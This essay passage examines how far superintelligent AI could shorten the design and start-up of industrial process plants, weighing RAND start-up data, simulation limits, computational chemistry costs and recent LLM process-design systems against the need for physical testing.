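Human engineers sometimes design a new process that works the first time. In the RAND study, 21 of 43 plants reached 85 per cent of nameplate capacity in months seven to twelve. Nine of the 43 had no new process steps, so at least 12 of the 34 plants with new steps, or more than a third, must have reached that level. They had six months for start-up and repairs first. Merrow and colleagues also say that when a highly innovative project goes smoothly, "an element of luck as well as skill is involved". A superintelligence would have to get such results reliably.

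### Thinking instead of testing

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Its online supplement includes *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, which accepts that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. But it lists several ways to wait less:

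- notice that earlier observations already contain the answer
- find a faster test that is just as reliable
- run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel
- ask several questions in one complicated test
- build equipment that runs experiments faster
- design something that works whichever of the leading hypotheses is true

Engineers already use some of these methods. Suppose a company wants to know how seven factors, such as temperature and feed purity, affect a catalyst. It could run one baseline test and then change one factor at a time, which takes eight runs, but it would be estimating each effect from only two of them. If it instead changes several factors at once in a balanced pattern, also over eight runs, it can estimate each effect by comparing the averages of two groups of four. This cuts the variance from random error to a quarter, so the one-at-a-time method would need about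 four times as many runs to be as precise. However, the results can be misleading if some factors strengthen each other's effects. A better reasoner could work out the effects from more complicated patterns and so learn more from each run.

The supplement's historical examples are less convincing. The Human Genome Project finished early because researchers kept improving their methods, and it mapped most of the genome in its last two years. But it still took 13 years instead of the planned 15, and it repeated one kind of measurement an enormous number of times. A new plant needs many different measurements, some of them slow.

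Space probes usually have to work on the first attempt, and *If Anyone Builds It* points out that engineers therefore take great care to get them right. But part of that care is physical testing, such as shaking the finished probe and running it hot and cold in a vacuum chamber before launch. Probes show that people can avoid repeated full-scale failures, but only with plenty of tests on the ground.

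The supplement also says that careful thinkers could tell Einstein's theory of gravity was right well before astronomers tested it on starlight in 1919, because it already explained Mercury's orbit. This is a good example of old data settling a new question. In 1911 Einstein calculated half the correct value for how much the sun bends starlight, and he corrected it by completing the theory, before anyone had measured the bending. But astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit very precisely, and the theory had no constants that could be adjusted to fit it. A theory of how powder flows through a feeder has many adjustable constants, such as the powder's stickiness, and someone has to measure them for each powder.

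Designing for several hypotheses can be cheap. According to the supplement, engineers programmed GPS satellites to keep time both with and without Einstein's correction. Process designers can similarly install two versions of a doubtful piece of equipment. Suppose a $3 billion plant has a 50 per cent chance of working, and the only doubt is its reactor. A second reactor of a different design costs $200 million and has its own independent 50 per cent chance. Installing both raises the plant's chance of success to 75 per cent and cuts the expected cost of getting a working plant from $6 billion to about $4.3 billion. The method becomes impractical when there are many doubts, since ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

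### What a simulation has to include

The journalist Timothy Lee argues in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* (Understanding AI) that an accurate simulation needs a lot of real-world data first. By 2021 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. The real miles let Waymo check and improve its simulator. When Lee wrote the essay, Waymo's cars still had trouble with situations that are hard to simulate, such as a police officer directing traffic.

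Lee makes a similar argument about rockets. A simulator has to leave some things out, and its programmers need to know what can safely be omitted, which depends on how rockets fail. A team that overlooks a type of failure when it designs the rocket will probably overlook it in the simulator too.

The best reply is that many failures that seem unforeseeable could have been predicted. SpaceX knew about the risk of sloshing fuel before it ruined the second Falcon 1 flight, and an engineer could have calculated the leftover thrust that ruined the third. A more thorough designer might have prevented both failures without any flight data. Lee is right that a simulator can't show what its programmers left out, but a superintelligence would presumably leave out less.

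Could a superintelligence avoid most measurements by calculating everything from the laws of physics? Physicists have known the equations that govern ordinary chemistry for about a century, but solving them exactly takes far too much computation. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom together have 28 electrons. Recording the electrons' joint state on a grid with only ten points in each direction would require storing 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

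Chemists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones take much longer as the number of electrons grows. Suppose a supercomputer needs one minute to calculate the behaviour of 100 electrons by a rough method and 100 minutes by a better one. If the time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for the rough method and the fourth power for the better one, 10,000 electrons would take about two years by the rough method and 19,000 years by the better one. A platinum catalyst particle three nanometres wide has roughly 10,000 outer electrons.

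Small errors in a calculated energy barrier also matter, because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on the barrier. At 250°C, an error of 10 kilojoules per mole changes the predicted speed about tenfold. Even an error of 4 kilojoules per mole, which chemists regard as very good, changes it by a factor of about 2.5. In the solvent plant, a much smaller error in the reaction's speed would be enough to overload the recycle loop. A chemist could measure the speed on the bench in an afternoon, so measuring it would often be easier than calculating it, even for a superintelligence.

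These limits apply to known methods, and a superintelligence might find better ones. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments, although simulating the folding directly would have taken far too long. But AlphaFold 2 learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that researchers had measured over decades, and nobody has a comparable collection of measurements on ageing catalysts or sticky powders.

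A designer can also choose materials and reactions whose behavior is easy to predict. Engineers can calculate how much water will come out of a pipe even though they can't predict every swirl inside it. A superintelligence could choose liquids over powders, well-studied metals over new ones, and reactions with few by-products. This argument is stronger than one that relies on a new AlphaFold, because it doesn't depend on a breakthrough in computing.

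There is a similar dispute about whether a superintelligence could build molecular machines at the first attempt. Engineers can often design a new circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already measured how the chips behave. Sceptics say nobody has measured a comparable set of molecular parts. Their opponents answer that a superintelligence would need only a few predictable parts and could search a vast number of possibilities for them. The RAND data favour the sceptics' view that designs are more predictable when they use parts already measured, since plants with no new steps averaged 94 per cent of nameplate capacity. The data don't show how well a much better designer would predict new steps.

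A superintelligence can't work out a fact if the available data contains no evidence of it. If nobody has drilled into a coal seam, it can use data from nearby seams to estimate how wet the coal is, but it can't know. It would have to take a sample or design equipment that tolerates the whole plausible range of moisture.

### AI systems that design processes

Large language models, AI systems trained mainly on text, can already do some process design. *Context is all you need* (2026) describes a system of two linked models. One works out how to separate a mixture, writing its own programs for the calculations. The other translates the design into the input language of the process simulator Chemasim, runs it and reads the results.

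*Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) describes a language model connected to a commercial simulator. The model analysed existing process designs and improved them step by step. It also built a design from a single request. It sometimes oversimplified or made calculation errors, so an expert still had to supervise it.

*From Text to Simulation* (2026) presents a system that turns a written description of a process into a simulation. Language models have difficulty choosing temperatures, flows and pressures that are consistent across all the connected process steps, so the system runs a simulator and adjusts the values based on the results.

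All three projects used a simulator to evaluate their designs, so they are useful evidence that AI can save engineers time, but weak evidence about whether a plant would work. A simulation does not show the effects of an impurity that nobody entered, or of bales full of stones.

Searching through more designs can even make a simulator's errors more harmful. Suppose 1,000 designs would each make a product for $100 a tonne, but the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $10. The lowest estimate will be about $68 a tonne. With a million such designs, it will be about $51. The design with the lowest estimate is no cheaper than the others, but the designer would have to test some of the designs to discover this.

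Reed (2026) argues more broadly in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most practice requires contact with the real world. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. For most tasks, Reed says, the available text describes the work but doesn't record it, so learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Some data, such as what customers will choose, don't exist until somebody offers them a product.

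Reed warns that some of the essay's claims are bombastic, and the argument about customers matters less for a process plant, whose main technical problems are physical. Instruments in process plants also log temperatures, pressures and flows, often for decades. But companies usually keep these records secret, as RAND found when it had to promise confidentiality. Reed thinks organisations with such data have more power than they realise. A superintelligence would start with far more knowledge than any engineer has had if it had every company's operating records, but would lack much of what it needed if it had only published papers.

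Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, took a middle position in an October 2024 essay. According to extracts on the website AI for Less Suffering, he proposed asking about "the marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps when other factors are in short supply. He expected those factors to limit progress eventually, but predicted that powerful AI could speed up certain biological discoveries at least tenfold, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Someone who expects faster progress can reply that nobody has shown that a superintelligence could not get around these limits.

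### How much time better thinking could save

The stages of the average plant in RAND's data add up to 90 months, including 24 for construction and 7 for start-up. If a superintelligence did all the research, definition and engineering instantly, 31 months would remain. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| RAND averages | 90 | 1 |
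| Research, definition and engineering take no time | 31 | 2.9 times |
| The same, but 12 months of physical tests remain | 43 | 2.1 times |
| No tests remain, and construction takes half as long | 19 | 4.7 times |
| 12 months of tests remain, and construction takes half as long | 31 | 2.9 times |

These figures are rough. The 59 months of research, definition and engineering include laboratory work and probably any pilot tests, and thinking alone cannot make a pilot plant run faster. The 12 months in the table is an invented figure. The stages also overlap. If builders normally start ten months before the drawings are finished, the original project takes 80 months and the basic speed-up falls to 2.6 times. But complete drawings and better planning would probably shorten construction and start-up, and robots might shorten construction much more.

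A tenfold speed-up would mean finishing the average plant in nine months, which looks difficult without much faster construction. This is compatible with Amodei's prediction, which was about the rate of discovery in a whole field. A field can make ten times as many discoveries by running ten times as many projects at once, even if each project takes as long as before.

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI complains that people have thought much more about how capable AI might become than about how hard particular technologies are to build. It wants researchers to pick a technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time or resources needed. One of its encouraging examples of such forecasting is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, made 41 years before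 a rocket first reached space.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples. The examples also show that proving something is possible is different from making it work. The German V-2 rocket, which reached space in 1944, had failed in its first two test launches two years earlier.

### How much output better thinking could add

The RAND equation predicted that the imaginary solids plant, with four new steps and only 20 per cent of its balances from earlier plants, would produce about 23 per cent of nameplate capacity. If a superintelligence could calculate the rest as accurately as if they had come from a running plant, the prediction would rise to about 50 per cent, which is much better but still poor.

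| Change to the solids plant | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| All balances known | 50% |
| One new step instead of four | 52% |
| All balances known and only one new step | 79% |

Avoiding three new steps would therefore help about as much as knowing every balance. However, the equation probably underestimates what a superintelligence could do, because it applies the same penalty for a new step however well the designer understands it. That penalty reflects how much human engineers typically failed to foresee, and a better designer would presumably foresee more. Nobody can say how much smaller the penalty would be, because people designed all the plants RAND studied.

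### What greater intelligence could do about each cause

Greater intelligence would help most with information that exists but that nobody uses. A superintelligence could check the design against every data sheet, old patent and accident report. It would still need access to the information, since the makers of the lead mill could not have known about the 30 kg lumps that their customer kept secret. It would also need the authority to act on what it found, because people at KiOR knew that the yields were low and Southern knew that Kemper's lining was bad, but both companies went ahead.

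A superintelligence should also be good at calculating the consequences of known laws. Engineers could have found the weak superheater tubes at Kemper with a standard stress calculation. A superintelligence could run that kind of calculation on every weld in the plant, including those no engineer had reason to suspect. Some problems would still be too large to calculate accurately, and others would depend on properties nobody had measured.

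When only a measurement can answer a question, intelligence can help designers choose a better measurement. In several of the failures described earlier, the missing test was affordable, such as a trial of one full-size bale line, one pipe carrying hot powder or one batch of real plastic waste. A designer who saw which unknown mattered most could test it first and skip some other tests, but would still need to run some.

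Slow faults are harder to detect, though parallel tests can help with some of them. The slowly weakening catalyst in the earlier example lost only 0.5 per cent of its activity in a five-day trial, too little to detect if each measurement has a random error of 1 per cent. But if a company tests 1,000 samples at once, the error in the average loss falls to about 0.045 per cent, which is small enough to reveal the decline within the five days. This assumes that the errors are independent, so a fault in a shared thermometer could spoil the result. Parallel tests can't reveal damage that begins only after a year, such as a crack that starts once corrosive chemicals have built up in a crevice. For those faults, a superintelligence could choose more resistant materials, make the parts easy to replace or plan for the plant to have a short life.

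Whether a superintelligence could prevent faults in management, labour, finance and regulation depends on how much it controls. Merrow and colleagues found that the owners of several of the plants with the longest delays had rushed the early stages. If a superintelligence could finish project definition in a day, owners would have no reason to skip it. But better design alone would not train welders or settle a dispute between contractors. In the model of an American reactor, complete and error-free drawings would have removed 20 to 37 per cent of the overrun. An AI that also directed the builders, or used robots instead, could remove more. It would still have to wait for permits unless a government waived them or it ignored the law.

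### Using only proven steps

A superintelligence could avoid much of the uncertainty by arranging proven process steps in new ways, though the new links between steps would still carry some risk. IPA's figure is a loss of 4.7 per cent of nameplate capacity for each new link, so five would reduce output by about 24 per cent of capacity. A superintelligence might reduce that loss considerably, because the uncertainty in a new link is mostly about flows and compositions, which are easier to calculate than the behaviour of a new reactor.

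It could also oversize equipment, as companies sometimes do deliberately. In the solvent plant, output falls by a third if 40 per cent of the oil reacts on each pass instead of 50 per cent. To prevent this, the designer could make the reactor 25 per cent larger and the recycle loop 50 per cent larger. By the rule that cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6, the reactor would cost about 14 per cent more and the loop about 28 per cent more. If the conversion might be as low as 25 per cent, the reactor would have to be twice as large and the loop three times as large, which would add 52 and 93 per cent to their costs. Oversizing is therefore a cheap way to allow for a small error in the predicted conversion, but it becomes expensive when the conversion is very uncertain. It also doesn't help with corrosion or blockages.

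Building many small units removes some of the scale-up problem and lets the designer replace a bad unit without stopping the rest. Cheap robot labour would weaken the usual objection that small units cost more, though they would still use more material for the same output.

These methods conflict with the aim of replacing the existing supply chain with a much simpler one. Proven steps rely on inputs from other specialised industries. Modern sulphuric acid plants, for example, use a vanadium catalyst, and the tubes in modern steam generators contain a lot of nickel and chromium. A designer who kept all the proven steps would also need most of the mines and factories that supply them. Removing those suppliers means changing the steps, and many of the replacements would be new.

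A superintelligence could search old records for methods to use as replacements. For example, before the vanadium catalyst, manufacturers made sulphuric acid in large lead-lined chambers, using nitrogen oxides to drive the reaction. The acid was weaker, but the process needed no solid catalyst. Old methods would carry less risk than a new invention, although few living people have run them, and the records may leave out details that every operator once knew.

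Delays in new steps matter less if the rest of the system can tolerate them. According to Epoch AI, Damon Binder found that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build a minimal solar power system that could double in size within weeks. But that doubling time applies only once the system works. If one essential process took three years to get running, the whole expansion would start three years late unless the old supply chain could provide a substitute.

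Suppose a simpler supply chain needs 50 new processes. If each has a 90 per cent chance of working the first time, far better than the record of the RAND plants, the chance that all 50 will work is only 0.5 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the chance that all 50 will work rises to about 60 per cent. However, they don't all need to work at once if the existing factories keep running. On average, five would fail in the first case and 0.5 in the second, and the superintelligence could repair the failed processes while using the ones that worked.

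Merrow and colleagues expected much better output from later plants of the same design, but only if their designers waited to see how the first one ran. A superintelligence in a hurry would have to either build many copies at once, which might all have the same fault, or wait several months to find the first one's problems.
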